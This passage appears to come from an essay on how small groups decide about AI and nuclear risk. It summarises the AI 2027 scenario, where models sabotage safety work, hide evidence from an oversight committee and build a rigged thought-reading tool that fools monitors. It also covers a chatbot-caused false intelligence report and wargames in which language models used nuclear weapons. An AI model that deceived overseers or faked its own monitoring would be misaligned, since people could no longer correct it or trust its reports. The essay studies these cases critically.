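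The hydrogen bomb debate produced both the argument that a rival will go ahead anyway and a possible answer to it, the Fermi–Rabi pledge, which relied on detecting tests instead of on trust. A training run produces no fallout to detect, but it needs many advanced chips. Hatz cites Mauricio Baker's argument that verification might be manageable if inspectors concentrated on hardware. In 2024 Klyman and Piliero estimated that the United States and China together had more than two-thirds of the world's computing power for AI. An agreement between the two governments could therefore cover most of the companies that matter, though it would have to be much more open than Kennedy's assurance about Turkey.

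### The committee in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, explicitly forecasts a small group's decision about advanced AI. In the story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain relies on a model named Agent-4 for its AI research. In September 2027, an older model, Agent-3, finds that adding random noise to Agent-4 improves its performance on some safety work, as if Agent-4 had been sabotaging that work. Tools for inspecting Agent-4's internal activity also detect signs of deception. The safety team wants to stop using Agent-4, but a Chinese company, DeepCent, is only two months behind.

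A whistleblower leaks the team's memo to the *New York Times*. The White House sets up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and several government employees. Worried researchers ask the committee to stop all internal use of Agent-4. Other researchers and executives reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that slowing down would give up the American lead. The chief executive pretends to be neutral and proposes more safety training and monitoring, which would let work continue at almost full speed.

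The story then splits into two endings. In one, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, whose successor eventually helps bring about human extinction. In the other, the committee slows down, and outside researchers help build a safer system. That system obeys a very small group of senior company and government officials, which gives them "power over the fate of humanity", according to *AI 2027*.

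The argument for continuing is close to the one that persuaded Truman in 1950. The committee has strong reasons to think a rival will build the technology and spends less effort on whether both sides could stop. Its members hear about a last-minute treaty but consider it extreme and unlikely. After the vote to continue, China offers major concessions in return for a pause, and the president turns them down because the United States is winning.

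The scenario depends on several assumptions about who would take part in the decision. Government officials have seats on the committee only because someone leaked a memo. In 2026, companies still made the decisions to delay models themselves. Much like the Chicago scientists in 1945, the researchers who best understand the danger apparently can't vote, but they can speak to the committee and they get a better hearing than the scientists did. Congress issues subpoenas and foreign governments demand a pause, but neither they nor rival companies have seats.

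It also assumes that a vote settles the matter. Kennedy could overrule the ExComm, and many chief executives can overrule their colleagues. When a vote is binding, the voting rule matters as much as the members. Two people changing sides would have reversed the 6–4 result, but a rule requiring seven votes to continue would have stopped Agent-4 without anyone changing their mind. However, all ten members depend on evidence from the same company, where Agent-4 already runs much of the daily work, so their mistakes could be highly correlated.

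The close vote serves to branch the story and isn't evidence that a real committee would be so evenly split. The assumption of a single dominant company has already become less plausible. AI Futures' *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) gives OpenBrain two strong competitors, each only a month behind. One committee's decision to stop would accomplish much less there, unless the competitors had to stop too.

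### AI as an adviser to the group

In the ending where work continues, the committee's next model, Agent-5, learns what evidence would make the members stop and keeps it from them. It also builds a rigged tool for reading AI thoughts, which gives correct answers in every test but falsely reports that Agent-5's thoughts are harmless. Agent-5 is a far more capable version of Janis's mindguard. But a less capable AI adviser with no hidden aim can also mislead a group.

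In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an American intelligence report identified a Chinese ship in the Middle East as carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, revealed in September that the intelligence report was false. Their CNN account relies on four people familiar with the episode, and Schuler (2026) summarises it in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*.

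An analyst at Special Operations Command had asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot reportedly combined public information with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military. Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship, and aircraft were already in the air, when officials examined the underlying intelligence and stopped the operation. CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying.

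One source told CNN that the report "almost started a war", a phrase The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) also quotes. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, argues that the incident could have led to human extinction. That would have required several more steps. China might have protested, seized an American ship or done nothing, and even a fight at sea would not necessarily have become nuclear. But he is right that people worried about rogue AI should also pay attention to failures like this one, in which the chatbot did not escape or disobey anyone.

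The report's familiar format seems to have made the mistake harder to notice. An officer who receives a chatbot's answer may doubt it, but the same answer in a standard report looks like the work of trained analysts. CNN found that the American military and intelligence agencies have no single standard for checking information from AI. Reports that use AI could at least identify which conclusions came from a model and link them to the original evidence. The officials who stopped the boarding had to go back to that evidence themselves.

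Accurate information would not solve the whole problem. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, argue that AI could overwhelm leaders who already struggle to grasp large numbers of deaths. They call this difficulty psychic numbing. They describe a survey that asked nearly 3,000 American adults about a hypothetical ground war with Iran that the United States could win. In the scenario, a nuclear strike on a city would end the war sooner and save American troops. When the strike would kill 100,000 civilians, 31.6 per cent preferred it to continuing the ground war, and 27.6 per cent did when it would kill two million.

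The participants then saw both strikes together. Support for the larger one fell to 5.1 per cent, but 40 per cent chose one of the two. Slovic and Lin conclude that the larger strike made the smaller one look more attractive. The figures give this only modest support because, if each person chose one option, about 35 per cent chose the smaller strike, not much more than the 31.6 per cent who had chosen it without the comparison. The evidence for numbing is stronger, and the sharp fall in support for the larger strike shows how much a choice can depend on the list of options. An AI system that drafts that list could influence a president without recommending anything.

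Researchers have also put language models in the leaders' place. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had eight AI agents act as fictional countries for 14 turns. The agents chose from 27 actions ranging from negotiation to nuclear attack. The team tested five models in three scenarios: an invasion, a cyberattack and a neutral start. All five models sometimes escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases a model used nuclear weapons.

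Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play opposing leaders in 21 simulated nuclear crises. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, though all-out nuclear attacks were rare. The models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but none gave way or withdrew. Khrushchev did withdraw in 1962 and presented it as a success.

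These experiments show what models do in games with no real casualties, where a model may treat a crisis as a contest to win. The models tested are also older than those companies offer now. But it would be unwise to assume that a model has learned the restraint of real leaders just because it was trained on accounts of them.

*Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, compared 214 national security experts with language models simulating teams of such experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The humans and the models broadly agreed, but differed significantly on particular actions. When the models simulated discussions, the simulated players showed what the researchers called "farcical harmony". Telling a model that the players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference. A leader who asked a model to simulate a debate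 among advisers could therefore get something that looks like dissent but has very little of the value of real dissent.

A group could still use AI to check its work. It could ask a model to find the evidence against a report or to develop an option that nobody had proposed, such as a test ban in 1950. It would be riskier for every adviser to consult the same model before a meeting without first writing down their own views, because their opinions would then be more correlated.

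### A hotline for AI incidents

In September 2026 Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University published proposals for preventing an AI accident from starting a war, as Baptista and Chen report. Sisson wants the United States and China to allow only humans to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on each other's nuclear command systems or important infrastructure. Jiang proposes a military hotline between the two countries, which one government could use to tell the other that an AI operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation.

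The proposals extend a November 2024 agreement between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. They appeared shortly before Xi's planned visit to the White House, where AI was on the agenda (Lonergan 2026, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*). Neither government had publicly endorsed the proposals by mid-September.

The best-known precedent is the direct teleprinter link that Washington and Moscow agreed to set up in June 1963 as a result of the missile crisis. During the crisis, official messages between them had taken hours, and Khrushchev resorted to broadcasting a letter on the radio. President Johnson used the link during the Middle East war of 1967, after Israeli forces attacked the American intelligence ship *Liberty*. He told the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that American aircraft were flying to the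 ship to investigate, so that Moscow would not misread their purpose.

An AI hotline could do the same when a government knows what its systems have done, but often it might not know. Fortune reports that Hugging Face detected the intrusion by OpenAI's agents days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own testing. If the target had been a Chinese network, an American official on a hotline could not have explained the attack during those days. Sharif may have been in a similar position in 1999, when Clinton asked him about missile preparations that he said he had not ordered. The hotline would therefore need a domestic rule requiring companies to report such incidents to their government quickly, even before they understand the cause.

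The other side would also have to believe the explanation. Johnson was describing aircraft that the Soviets could watch, but a claim that an AI agent acted without orders is much harder to check. A government that had ordered the attack would say the same thing. Shutting down the system or sharing technical records would make the claim more credible, though military secrecy would limit how much either side could share.

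A call might also go unanswered. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, whom Baptista and Chen cite, notes that Chinese officials refused American calls over the suspected spy balloon in February 2023. She thinks nobody in the Chinese system wants to speak to the Americans until the top leaders have agreed on a response, which may take days. A faster phone line wouldn't shorten that delay. Washington has a different problem because it divides responsibility for AI security among several agencies, while China's foreign ministry assigns AI to its arms control department.

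Agreeing on some messages in advance might help governments communicate faster. Klyman and Piliero suggest borrowing from the Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, under which each side warned the other about dangerous manoeuvres. Governments could use similar notices for AI incidents or the start of large training runs. If leaders had already approved the form of a notice, a duty officer could send or acknowledge it without waiting days for permission.

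The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear forces expired in February 2026 without a replacement. *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (Perry World House, 2026) argues that agreements covering both AI and nuclear weapons might have more potential than agreements covering only one. Both governments would have to communicate any such agreement to the people operating their systems. In October 1962, Moscow received the American message about surfacing signals, but the Soviet commanders said it did not reach their submarines.
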